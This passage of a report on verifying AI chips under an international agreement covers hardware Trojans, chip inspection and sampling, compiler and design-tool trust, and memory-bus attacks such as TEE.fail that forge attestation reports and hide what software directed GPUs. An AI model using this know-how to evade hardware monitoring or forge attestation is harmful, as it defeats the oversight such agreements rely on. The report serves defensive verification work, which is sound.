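| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method missed nothing, but bright marks on the 65-nanometre pictures caused errors. A verifier could use both methods, since they tend to fail on different kinds of picture. Even for the 28-nanometre chip, the computing took only about a day on a laptop, and people needed another two to four hours to check the results.

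False alarms would be a bigger problem on an AI chip. At the 2023 rate of about one per 3,000 cells, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms, and someone would have to check each one. A security block with 300,000 cells would produce about 100, so the proposal to scan only that block makes sense.

NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use processes several generations beyond 28 nanometres. The results show that layout checking works on older chips and give some reason to expect it to work less well on newer ones.

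### Opposite circuits that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues found that some cells with different functions look the same even in ideal pictures, so better microscopes alone would not tell them apart. They compared cells by their vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots. To remove noise, they lined up 50 examples of each type of cell and kept only the vias that most of them shared. They then scored each pair of cell types by the share of vias that matched, so a pair in which 12 of 16 matched scored 0.75.

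Pairs of cells in the three older libraries scored between 0.35 and 0.37 on average, compared with 0.5 at 28 nanometres. Five pairs at 28 nanometres scored a perfect 1, although the two cells in each pair had different functions. The 40- and 90-nanometre libraries had one such pair each. Most of the closest matches were between cells with opposite functions. For example, some buffers, which pass a signal on unchanged, had the same pattern of vias as inverters, which reverse it.

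Dorschel and colleagues used these pairs to design a Trojan for Ibex, a small open-source processor core that OpenTitan also uses. Ibex checks whether a program has permission to use protected resources. They made this check always succeed by swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre version, with no new wiring. They didn't manufacture the altered processors. On an attestation chip, a similar change could let unapproved firmware read the signing key.

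They also found a remedy with little overhead, which was to configure the design software not to use the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs at 28 nanometres. The resulting processor was 0.013 per cent larger, its timing was 0.047 per cent worse, and it used 0.022 per cent more power. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced.

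This is encouraging for rivals who design a new security processor together, because they could choose an older process and ban the confusing cells from the start. It doesn't help with GPUs already in data centres. Dorschel and colleagues also consider only attackers who swap one standard cell for another, but a dishonest factory could do much more.

### Changes to the silicon itself

Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. In 2013 Georg Becker and three colleagues proposed a Trojan that changes only the dopants in existing transistors. This can hold a transistor's output constant without altering its shape or wires. The team wrote that such Trojans resist even "fine-grain optical inspection", according to Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*.

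One of their examples was the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Becker (2013) showed in his conference slides that its final stage encrypts one random 128-bit number, *c*, with another, *k*:

output = AES(*k*, *c*)

If a Trojan fixes all of *k* and all but *n* bits of *c* at values the attacker knows, the output has only 2ⁿ possible values. With *n* = 32, that is about 4.3 billion, which a computer can try quickly. The output still looks random because AES, a standard cipher, scrambles it. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors* reports that the altered generator passed both its own self-test and NIST's statistical tests.

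A self-test usually reduces a circuit's responses to a short checksum, and a faulty circuit can occasionally produce the same checksum as a correct one. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) proposes defences against Trojans designed to do this.

This Trojan could make a chip generate a guessable device key in front of inspectors who had just compared its wiring with the design. The inspectors could prevent this by contributing their own secret numbers to the key.

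Some electron microscope techniques do make dopants visible, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and hard to apply evenly across a whole chip. These techniques, too, are therefore more plausible for a small security block. As of 2014, when Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues extended the original work in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, nobody had reported a hardware Trojan outside research. This is weak reassurance, because a successful Trojan of this kind would be hard to find.

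### A trigger made from a capacitor

Another Trojan, built by Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) in *A2*, evades testing but adds circuitry that a microscope could find. Its trigger consists of a capacitor, which stores electric charge, and a few transistors. It takes up about as much space as a single cell and fits into a gap that ordinary layouts leave empty.

Each time a chosen wire switches, a little charge flows into the capacitor. The wire rarely switches in normal use, so the charge leaks away. An attacker can run a program that switches the wire repeatedly until the capacitor fills and activates the Trojan. The Trojan can then give the attacker's program privileges it should not have. A tester would trigger the Trojan only by happening to run a similar program.

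A conventional digital trigger would need hundreds of logic gates to count the switches. *When Capacitors Attack* points out that earlier detection methods assumed Trojans would be digital, which A2 is not. But a layout comparison doesn't require activating the Trojan. The extra cell appears where the design has a gap, and Baker and colleagues conclude that delayering part of the chip might be enough to find it.

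Designers can also try to leave attackers no gaps. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, strengthened layouts for a 7-nanometre process against three expert attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses. Careful layout can therefore make a Trojan harder to insert, but the chip still needs inspection.

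### Looking without destroying

Imaging every chip without damaging it would largely settle the disagreement. X-ray imaging comes closest, since it can build a three-dimensional picture of a chip's wiring, but Dorschel and colleagues note that the work so far has needed a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-ray beams. In 2019 a team working at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland imaged selected regions of chips with 16-nanometre transistors at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. A state might use this method to study a few suspicious chips, but checking 100,000 GPUs this way would be impractical.

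Infrared light is far more practical. Silicon is transparent to it, so a camera can photograph the transistor layer through the back of a chip. In 2023 the hardware designer Andrew Huang proposed inspecting chips this way while they remain on their circuit boards. The method needs a package that leaves the back of the chip exposed, and on a GPU someone would have to remove the heat sink.

The camera blurs together details less than about 500 nanometres apart, because ordinary optics can't separate details much smaller than half the wavelength of the light, and silicon is transparent only at wavelengths above roughly 1,000 nanometres. It could reveal a block that is much larger than declared or a processor that the drawings omit, but not a single swapped cell.

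Chip designers could make infrared inspection more useful. Dorschel and colleagues mention research on adding tiny metal structures to cells so that each type looks different under near-infrared light. If this worked at scale, inspectors could check the cells in every chip without destroying any. A rival state would still want to take some chips apart to confirm that the metal structures matched the circuits beside them.

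Engineers can also measure a chip's power use or radio emissions to look for signs of extra circuitry. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) applies power measurements to screening large numbers of chips, since imaging is slow, expensive and often destructive. But *Two Countermeasures* reports that these methods usually can't detect Trojans more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the original design. On a GPU with 80 billion transistors, a Trojan with fewer than 8 million might go unnoticed, and A2 needs only a handful.

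### How many chips to destroy

Without a way to check every chip, the verifier has to rely on sampling. If a fraction *f* of the chips are altered and the verifier examines *n* at random, the same formula applies as for random checks of network traffic:

chance of finding an altered chip ≈ 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose a prover has 100,000 chips and 1 per cent are altered. A random sample of 300 then has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one altered chip. If only one chip is altered, the chance of including it is 300 in 100,000, or 0.3 per cent.

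| Altered chips among 100,000 | Chance that 300 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance | Cost at $30,000 a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 300 | $9 million |
| 100 | 26% | 2,950 | $89 million |
| 10 | 3% | 25,900 | $777 million |
| 1 | 0.3% | 95,000 | $2.85 billion |

Destroying 300 chips to detect a large fraud costs little compared with the value of the data centre, but finding a single altered chip this way would mean destroying nearly every chip in it.

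These figures assume that analysts always recognise an altered chip. If they recognised only half, as in the 2023 test at 28 nanometres, they would detect the fraud involving 1,000 altered chips about 78 per cent of the time with a sample of 300. That figure holds only if they miss altered chips by chance, for example because of dust on a particular chip. If the attacker has swapped two cells that always look the same, the analysts will miss the change in every chip, however many they examine.

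The verifier must also choose which chips to inspect itself, preferably after the prover has installed them. If the prover or the factory could predict the choice, it would make sure the inspected chips matched the design.

### When one altered chip is enough

Harack and colleagues accept that random inspection can seriously constrain a cheat who has to alter a broad range of hardware, but they consider it inadequate when one altered chip can defeat the whole system.

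Hiding a large training run usually requires altering many chips. If each chip logs its own work, a prover that wants to conceal what 1,000 GPUs are doing has to alter nearly all of them to produce false logs. Similarly, a chip that leaks its device key lets a server impersonate only that chip. Inspecting a sample of chips works well against these violations because the sample is more likely to include an altered chip when more chips have been altered.

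A single altered chip, however, could be enough to steal secrets, since it could leak unencrypted data from all the chips around it. This threatens the prover more than the verifier, especially if a company in the rival state designed the chips.

One altered chip in the checking equipment may also be enough to defeat the check. If a single computer compares the prover's claimed results with a rerun, a Trojan in that computer could approve every false claim. The same applies to a device that monitors a site's only outside connection. Such devices are few, so the states can dismantle a large share of them and run duplicates from different makers.

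Each group is therefore right about a different kind of violation. Destroying a small sample of AI chips is a reasonable way to look for widespread fraud in their security blocks, provided the imaging works on chips made with such advanced processes. But it cannot protect secrets that could leak from a single chip.

### Every chip can match a dishonest design

Even a perfect comparison shows only that a chip matches its design. It would not expose a backdoor in the design itself.

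Much of the research on Trojans avoids this problem by assuming an honest designer, as Dorschel and colleagues do. Other methods compare a suspect chip with a "golden chip" known to be free of Trojans, which a verifier that distrusts the designer does not have. The verifier could compare chips with one another, but this would expose only those that differ from the rest.

Baker and colleagues therefore say the verifier must first show that the manufactured chip matches the claimed design, then that the design contains no backdoor. The designer's source code describes the circuit in a specialised programming language, and they list matching this code to a scanned layout as an open research problem. Analysts could extract the circuit from the scan, or they could regenerate the layout from the source code. The second approach raises the question of whether the design software can be trusted.

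The designer also has to disclose enough of the design to allow a comparison. The projects that publish most of their security circuitry have an advantage, since anyone can study their source code before an agreement exists. For a proprietary GPU, the verifier would have to either obtain trade secrets or work out the circuit's purpose from the extracted netlist, which would be extremely slow for anything larger than the security block.

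A scan can help even without the full design. Baker and colleagues suggest using it to check a chip's stated performance by working out how many operations its circuits can complete per clock cycle. A designer that understated this number could help its government hide computing power in violation of an agreement limiting it.

### What a proof about the design adds

Reviewers can read source code and run tests, but a competent attacker will choose a trigger that tests are unlikely to hit. Formal verification offers stronger evidence because it proves mathematically that a design satisfies a stated property for every possible input.

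Take a simplified permission check that should allow access only when the processor is in mode 3. A Trojan version might also allow access when a 64-bit input equals a secret value *T*:

honest: allow = (mode = 3)

Trojan: allow = (mode = 3) or (input = *T*)

Trying every input at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A verification program instead treats the mode and the input as unknowns and searches for a combination that breaks the rule "if allow is true, the mode is 3". It would return *T* as a counterexample for the Trojan version and prove that the version without the Trojan has none.

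With an information-flow check, a related technique listed in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, designers can follow a secret such as a device key through a circuit and test whether it affects any output that it shouldn't. Other methods look for circuits that appear to have no use, or for wires that ordinary inputs almost never switch.

A proof covers only the property that someone thought to state. If reviewers prove that the key affects only the chip's signatures, a dishonest designer could still leak the key through those signatures, and the proof would remain valid. Similarly, proving that a circuit followed the Dual_EC_DRBG standard would not have settled the doubts about the standard itself.

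The proof also describes an idealised digital circuit, so it would not cover a capacitor that slowly collects charge or a factory that changed the dopants. A verifier therefore needs both a proof that the design has the right properties and physical inspection to show that the factory built that design.

Baker and colleagues consider formal verification labour-intensive and difficult to apply to complex hardware, although they think progress in AI could reduce the cost. A small security processor is a much better candidate than a leading GPU, which is a poor one, particularly if both states agree on the properties to be verified before engineers start designing the processor.

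## Can the compilers and design tools be trusted?

A proof about a chip's source code does not cover changes that design software makes while turning the code into a layout. Firmware has the same gap. Engineers read its source code, but the chip runs a binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from that source. Two states could approve every line of source together and still get a chip with a backdoor if the compiler or design software secretly inserted one.

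### How clean source code can give a dishonest program

Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explained the problem in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). The attack he described had three stages.

1. He altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a password that he knew. The login program's source stayed clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source would see the trick.
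2. Programmers had written the compiler in the language it compiled, so they used each version to build the next. Thompson added another alteration, which took effect when the compiler compiled its own source and put both alterations into the new copy.
3. He compiled the altered source once, installed the result, and deleted the alterations from the source. After that, the compiler's clean source still produced an altered compiler, which still added the password to the login program.

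Thompson concluded that nobody can trust code they "did not totally create" themselves. In chip attestation, an altered compiler could make start-up code report the approved hash whatever firmware was running. If both states compiled the clean source with that compiler, they would get the same altered binary and sign its hash as the reference value.

Thompson got the idea from a 1974 US Air Force study of the Multics operating system by Paul Karger and Roger Schell. He also tried it on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* recounts that a bug made the altered compiler grow by one byte each time the group rebuilt it. The group noticed the growth and experimented until the self-copying broke, but Thompson wasn't sure they ever understood what had happened.

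Criminals have since attacked programmers' tools with simpler methods. In 2015 attackers persuaded developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software, which added malicious code to an estimated 4,000 or more iPhone and iPad apps. The counterfeit didn't copy itself into new compilers, so a clean copy of Xcode was enough to fix the problem, whereas Thompson's attack would survive a rebuild from clean source.

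### Checking one compiler with another

Rebuilding a suspect compiler with itself doesn't expose the attack, because an altered compiler copies its alterations into the new build. Comparing the output of two different compilers doesn't expose it either, since even unaltered compilers usually generate different machine instructions from the same source.

David A. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), develops a way around this that Henry Spencer had suggested in 1998. Suppose a state has a suspect compiler binary, A, what the maker says is A's source code, and an independent compiler, T, from another supplier.

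1. The state compiles A's source with T, which gives a new compiler, X. The instructions in X differ from those in A because T chose them. But X follows A's source, so it should translate programs exactly as an honest A would.
2. It compiles A's source again, this time with X, which gives Y.
3. It compares Y with A, bit by bit.

In symbols:

X = compile(source, T)

Y = compile(source, X)

If the maker built A from this source, using a compiler built from the same source, then Y and A should be identical. If the maker built A with an older version of the compiler, the state uses that version's source in step 1.

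| Suspect compiler A | Independent compiler T | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | Match |
| Altered | Honest | Mismatch |
| Honest | Altered in a way that affects the test | Mismatch |
| Altered | Altered to insert the same change | Match |

The method works only if T can compile A's source and the compiler that the source describes is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. The state also has to trust T, the machines that run the test, and the program that compares the files. T can be slow or even malicious, as long as its hidden functions don't affect this test. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a Lisp compiler with a deliberate Trojan.

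A match shows that the binary corresponds to the source, so the state can learn what the compiler does by reading the source, which may still contain harmful code. In 2016 programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding code to their programs that collected usage data, and Wheeler says his method would not typically catch this. A mismatch can come from sabotage or from something harmless, such as a date stored in the file. Wheeler recommends first repeating the maker's own build, but he found that even this often fails to reproduce the original binary because many organisations don't record everything that went into it.

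Diverse double-compiling still needs a trusted compiler, so Thompson's point stands, as a reader commented on LWN's *Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC) counters "trusting trust"* (2013). But the method makes the attacker's task much harder. Someone who altered compiler A must also have altered every independent compiler that anyone uses to check it, and the defender can choose those compilers after the attack. The United States and China could each test the same binary with a compiler of their own, without having to trust the other's choice.

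A state could even write a compiler for the purpose. AI has made this easier, though the results are still unreliable. Regehr (2026) examined a C compiler written by Anthropic's Claude and found reports that it had mistranslated 14 of 101 random test programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from another. In a double-compiling test, such errors would be more likely to cause a false alarm than a false match. The state would still have to read the new compiler, or trust the AI that wrote it.

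### Starting from 357 bytes

Another approach is to build the compiler up from a program so small that a person can check it by hand. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) reports that the developers of Guix, a Linux-based operating system, have largely done this. They started with hex0, a 357-byte program that turns pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes and ignores comments. For example, it turns the pair 58 into a byte that tells the processor to fetch a value from memory.

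The source code of hex0 is a commented list of the program's own bytes in hexadecimal, so Guix treats the binary as source. An engineer with a processor manual could check each byte against the instruction it is supposed to represent. At a minute per byte, that would take about six hours.

The developers then use hex0 to build a slightly more capable program, and use that to build the next. After several such steps they have M2-Planet, a simple compiler. M2-Planet builds Mes, which contains a C compiler, and Mes builds a small compiler called TinyCC. From TinyCC, the developers build old versions of GCC, then newer ones, and eventually more than 22,000 software packages. Each step starts from source code that people can read.

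As of 2023, the process still needed a program of about 25 megabytes to run the first builds, roughly 73,000 times the size of the 357-byte hex0. The process also ran on an existing Linux kernel that nobody had built from hex0. A malicious kernel or processor could alter a file as it was saved. The bootstrap worked only on Intel-compatible processors, but a compiler on such a machine can produce firmware for other chips.

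The two methods can support each other. Engineers compiled Mes on three Linux-based systems, using three major versions of GCC, and got identical binaries every time. Wheeler welcomed this as a real application of double-compiling, but thought it added limited confidence because the systems shared so many components. Rival states would want compilers with less shared ancestry.

### From source code to masks

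Chip design has a similar sequence of translations, and *ATTRITION* (2022) describes the usual order. Engineers write the design in a hardware description language such as Verilog. A synthesis program turns this into a netlist, and layout software then places the components and routes the wires between them. The finished layout goes to the factory, called a foundry.

The factory prints each layer onto the silicon using patterned plates called masks. More software turns the layout into these masks. The smallest features on a leading chip print correctly only if the mask distorts them in advance, so the masks don't look exactly like the layout.

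| Step | Output | What a dishonest program could do | A possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Netlist | Add or change logic | Compare the netlist's logic with the source |
| Placement and routing | Layout | Put extra components in gaps, or make a signal arrive late | Extract a netlist from the layout and compare; recalculate the timing |
| Mask preparation | Mask patterns | Change the shapes that the factory prints | Recalculate the patterns and inspect the masks |

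Nearly all of these checks use software too. Engineers often get it from the same companies that supply the design tools.

### Attacks through the design tools

Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026), in *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, studied how someone could attack a chip purely through its design software. They combined known ways of compromising software with known attacks on chip designs, which gave 717 possible routes. After examining open-source tools, they rated 60 of the routes as highly feasible, and they carried out three attacks on a working set of such tools.

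The largest group of routes, 216 of the 717, led to hardware Trojans or backdoors. But 32 of the 60 routes rated most feasible involved abusing access or disrupting the system. The ratings reflect how well evidence about the tools supports each route, and Hashmat and colleagues did not test most of the routes. The study is therefore better evidence that design tools are exposed to attack than that an attacker could use them to insert a useful Trojan.

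The exposure comes partly from outside code. In Yosys, an open-source synthesis program, more than 90 per cent of the functions built into the binary came from outside libraries. Some libraries that these tools use had not been updated in more than ten years. Commercial tools contain outside code too. Cadence, a leading supplier, acknowledges in its annual report that open-source components may make its products vulnerable.

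A design file can also attack a tool that nobody has tampered with. *HeisenTrojans* (2023) describes files that exploit a bug in a design program to take control of the computer running it. The attack adds no suspicious circuitry, so checks on the hardware design find nothing. This is especially dangerous in a joint project where engineers from rival states exchange design files. One side could send a harmless-looking circuit, take over the other side's computer, and alter the software that checks for Trojans. Each side should therefore open the other's files on isolated machines that it can wipe afterwards.

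States could limit how much of the design any one tool can access. *TPAD* (2015) proposes splitting a chip into its main circuit and a circuit that detects Trojans while the finished chip is running, and processing them separately. When a tool processes one part, the other is left as an empty box, so the tool can't tailor a Trojan to escape the detector. To keep the parts separate, the states would also have to prevent a tool from saving information about the main circuit and using it when it later processed the detector.

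Automatic searches of the finished netlist are less promising. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) inserted Trojan-like patterns into netlists as large as those of industrial chips, and representative machine-learning detectors failed to find them.

### Running the design tools again

Software developers can check a binary using a reproducible build. If the same source, tools and settings always give exactly the same output, anyone can repeat the build on their own computer and compare hashes. Two states could check a chip layout this way, each using its own machines, without having to trust the other's.

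Checking a build by repeating it works only if every step is deterministic. According to *Lila* (2026), common obstacles in software include dates stored in the output, compilers that behave unpredictably, and differences between file systems. *Kettle* (2026) warns that a single unreproducible component breaks the guarantee. Chip layout software often divides its work among many processors, and the order in which they finish can change where components go. Even without tampering, two runs may therefore produce different layouts for the same circuit.

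Baker and colleagues identify this problem and also point to the amount of computing involved. They quote Amazon Web Services, which reported in 2023 that designing a modern chip uses 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Amazon rents out such cores, and its figure doesn't show how long repeating the final steps would take. If that needed 100,000 cores for a week, at 5 cents per core per hour, it would cost about $840,000, which a state could easily afford to check an important chip.

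The cost of computing is therefore a smaller obstacle than unpredictable output, secrecy and incomplete records. The designer would have to release the source code and settings for every tool, and the factory would have to share confidential details of its manufacturing process. Engineers also make late corrections to layouts by hand, so even deterministic tools would not reproduce the final layout unless someone had recorded every correction.

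Open-source projects have started to address this. Kourzanov and Anmol (2026), in *Reproducibility in open-source RISC-V HW flows*, used Guix to package tests and five ways of simulating processors, with the open CVA6 processor as their main example. Another laboratory can repeat the tests with the same version of every tool and compare the hashes. They left layout to future work.

*Kettle* describes a different proposal, the attested build, which replaces the repeated build with a signed record of how the original build took place. This could be useful for ordinary software. But if the signature came from a processor's security hardware, the states would be relying on chip attestation to show that a chip's attestation hardware could be trusted.

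### Comparing what the circuits do

Two chip layouts can differ and still do the same job. *They don't care about this* (2026) similarly distinguishes between software builds that match bit for bit and builds that only behave the same. Wheeler avoided comparing behavior because no method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave identically. Blocks of chip logic are easier to compare because each has a fixed number of inputs.

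Chip designers routinely make this comparison with software called an equivalence checker. Let f be the logic in the source, g the logic in the netlist, and *x* any possible input. The checker searches for an *x* such that:

f(*x*) ⊕ g(*x*) = 1

An equivalence checker searches for an input that makes the source and the netlist produce different outputs. If it proves that none exists, the two circuits do the same thing, however differently they are built. A chip also has registers, which store values from one clock cycle to the next. The checker normally pairs each register in the source with one in the netlist, then compares the logic between registers. If a Trojan added its own register to count towards a trigger, that register would be left unpaired.

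Equivalence checking can therefore serve much the same purpose as Wheeler's independent compiler. One company's program synthesises the circuit and another's checks it. An attacker would have to compromise both to hide a Trojan. The checker doesn't have to produce an efficient chip, so a state could write its own checker more easily than a competitive synthesis program. Some of the mathematical programs inside checkers can also output a step-by-step proof, which a much smaller program can verify. The state would still have to trust the software that translated the two circuits into mathematics.

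The comparison ignores timing, so it would miss a wire that a malicious layout program had made slightly too slow. Engineers also commonly run it with the chip's test mode switched off, because they add the test circuitry after writing the main source. It might therefore miss a hidden test connection that could read a key, so reviewers have to check the test mode separately.

Finding an independent supplier is a bigger problem. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, provide most of the world's advanced chip-design software. Synopsys and Cadence are American. Siemens EDA is German-owned, but it grew out of an American company and much of its business is subject to American export rules. For several weeks in 2025, the US government restricted all three companies' sales of design software to China.

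An American verifier could use Synopsys to check Cadence, which would help protect it against a dishonest company or employee. A Chinese verifier would worry that the US government had given both companies orders. It would want a Chinese checker, or an open-source one that its engineers had read and compiled themselves. It would also have to look for code that the tools share. Hashmat and colleagues found that Yosys and OpenSTA, an open-source timing program, both contain a logic library called CUDD. A Trojan in a shared library could compromise two tools that appeared to be independent.

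As with formal verification, this is more realistic for a small security processor than for a leading GPU, especially if the source code is public and open-source tools support the manufacturing process.

### Firmware that measures itself

Self-reporting creates a similar problem after manufacture, because nothing measures a chip's lowest layer of start-up code. If that code includes itself in the report, it can give the approved answer. Baker and colleagues compare this to Thompson's compiler, since in both cases the suspect program helps produce the evidence about itself. They still expect firmware attestation to expose less sophisticated Trojans.

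Adding another chip to read the firmware from outside helps only if the verifier has a reason to trust that chip's own start-up code. At some point the verifier needs evidence that doesn't pass through the code being checked, such as the stored bits that Baker and colleagues would read from dismantled chips. They suggest reading only the first piece of start-up code, which is often permanent. When it is, nobody can use an update to replace it after an inspection, although this also prevents the manufacturer from fixing a flaw in it that way.

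Inspectors could compare the recovered bits with a binary that both states had compiled from the approved source. But the processor that runs those bits could still contain a circuit designed to mishandle one sequence of instructions. Thompson warned in 1984 that such tampering becomes harder to find at lower levels of a system, and that skillful tampering with microcode, the instructions built into the processor itself, would be almost impossible to detect.

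### Where the checking can stop

Wheeler formally proved that a match in his test means that the binary corresponds to its source, provided that the independent compiler, the comparison program and the machines have no hidden function that affects the test. A state can't formally prove that this condition holds without relying on some other program or machine.

In practice, a state stops checking when any remaining deception seems too implausible or too expensive to worry about. Nobody has proved that the processor running hex0 runs it correctly. But an attacker would have had to design that processor to recognise an obscure 357-byte program, or something built from it, and to alter the result usefully several compilers later. The state can make such an attack even less plausible by repeating the build on processors from different makers and periods, including old and simple ones.

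For a jointly designed security processor, the two states could proceed as follows.

1. Each checks the compiler, either with an independent compiler of its own or by building it from a small hand-checked program.
2. Each compiles the approved firmware on its own machines, and they compare hashes.
3. One side generates the netlist and layout with the best tools available. Each then checks the results against the source with software it has chosen.
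4. Both sign a hash of the layout, and the factory accepts only the file with that hash.
5. Inspectors from both states check the preparation of the masks.

The states don't have to trust the same tools. China might rely on a Chinese compiler and the United States on an American one, and each could accept the same firmware for its own reasons. Countries without their own tools would have to use another country's, or trust that the two rivals hadn't colluded.

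The hashes are useful only until the design reaches the factory, because a finished chip has no hash that anyone can recompute. Wheeler regards the lack of a good equality test as the main technical obstacle to applying his method to hardware. He also identifies a legal obstacle, because companies that license circuit blocks to chip designers often forbid them to find out what is inside. The two states would have to exclude such blocks from the security processor, or obtain the right to read them before the design began.

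## Can keys and packaging withstand a state that holds the chip?

Even if two states have checked a security processor's design, compilers and masks, the finished device then sits in the prover's building for years. The prover can open a server at night, attach instruments to it, and ruin a few hundred chips while learning how to attack the others. Processor makers do not claim that their products can withstand an owner with this much access. Three attacks that academic researchers published in September and October 2025 show how little money the prover would need.

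### Three attacks on server memory

A processor keeps most of its working data in separate memory modules and encrypts whatever a trusted execution environment stores there. An attacker can fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its socket to record or alter the traffic. Such attacks once looked expensive. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues spied on memory traffic to learn which addresses a protected program was using. Later researchers put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000.

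| Attack | What the researchers obtained | Access needed | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | The attestation key of an Intel server with older (DDR4) memory | The inside of the server | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers | The inside of the server | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | The key that certifies attestation keys on an Intel server with current (DDR5) memory | The inside of the server and control of its operating system | Under $1,000 |

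SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the WireTap team, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used second-hand electronics. According to the Ritual essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they recovered a key in less than 45 minutes. They used the key to forge reports that passed Intel's own checking software. With one forged report, they joined a blockchain project's test network and received the secret that protects its data.

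Battering RAM came from KU Leuven in Belgium and two British universities. Its interposer both observes and alters the traffic, which let the team read and change protected memory. Intel acknowledges that an attacker could use either method to reach attestation keys.

The TEE.fail attack matters most for a treaty because it works on current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, recovered a certifying key from a processor that Intel still rated as fully up to date, and could then sign any report they liked on any machine. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still earned Intel's highest rating. The Ritual essay puts the time needed at about 15 minutes, while a news report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* puts it at three. According to the same news report, the attacker must also control the core of the operating system, which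 a prover already does.

The researchers also took signing keys from a program in a protected virtual machine on an AMD server. Those keys belonged to the program, not the processor.

The weakness is that these servers always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. An observer who can't decrypt anything can still recognise repeats and infer what they mean. Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided this but could protect only 512 megabytes, while the server version protects up to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the encryption engine with an update, so the weakness will remain for the life of these processors.

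Intel considers attacks of this kind outside the protection it offers, and it did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws. It says an optional mode on newer processors gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) adds three newer server processor families to the affected list and repeats the company's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations because AMD also considers such attacks outside the protection it offers. By contrast, AMD listed firmware updates for a 2026 flaw that let a dishonest host forge reports without touching the hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

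The companies' position makes sense for cloud computing, where the data centre's operator protects it from intruders, but under a treaty the operator's guards work for the prover.

A verifier could reduce the damage by accepting reports only from processors on its own list. One stolen key would then let the prover impersonate one listed machine, instead of any number of invented ones. But a state could attack every machine on the list. If it has 10,000 GPUs, with eight in each server, attacking all 1,250 servers at 15 minutes per server would take about 312 hours of work, which a team of ten could finish in less than a week.

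### A real GPU report from another computer

TEE.fail also defeated attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, though nobody extracted a key from a GPU. The researchers went through the processor beside it.

NVIDIA's protected mode depends on a protected virtual machine running on an Intel or AMD processor. The virtual machine configures the GPU, sends it encrypted data, and holds everything the GPU has yet to receive. The verifier therefore needs two reports, one from the processor about the virtual machine and one from the GPU about itself. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same pairing in NVIDIA's newer generation.

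Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report and obtained a genuine GPU report from a different computer. The two reports passed verification even though the AI work was running unprotected. A fresh random number from the verifier would not expose the attack, because the borrowed GPU can sign that number too.

How much this harms an agreement depends on what the verifier wants to know. The borrowed report still carries the borrowed GPU's identity, so a verifier that keeps a list of identities would notice one GPU being presented as two. The prover can't use TEE.fail to invent GPUs, but it can use it to lie about the software that was directing the real ones. A log that the GPU's own firmware writes and signs might still be trustworthy, but a safety test or a record of training that ran in the virtual machine would not be.

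Researchers who design new kinds of attestation often exclude such attacks. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for proving facts about AI models and the data behind them, treats the H100 as trusted and does not cover attacks on memory traffic or physically swapping GPUs. Those limits are sensible for a research prototype, but a state that holds the chip would try both kinds of attack.

### Whether anyone has extracted a GPU's own key

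Nobody is known to have published the extraction of an NVIDIA GPU's device identity key. In the closest recent result, *GPUBreach* (2026), an attacker's program recovered encryption keys that another program had left in a workstation GPU's memory for less than a millisecond. It succeeded in 44 of 1,000 attempts. The H100's identity key, however, is fused into the chip and should never enter GPU memory.

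The 2025 attacks don't transfer easily to the GPU. An H100's main memory sits inside the same package as the processor, which leaves no socket for an interposer. An attacker would have to open the package and probe the wiring, which Gu and colleagues expect would often destroy the chip.

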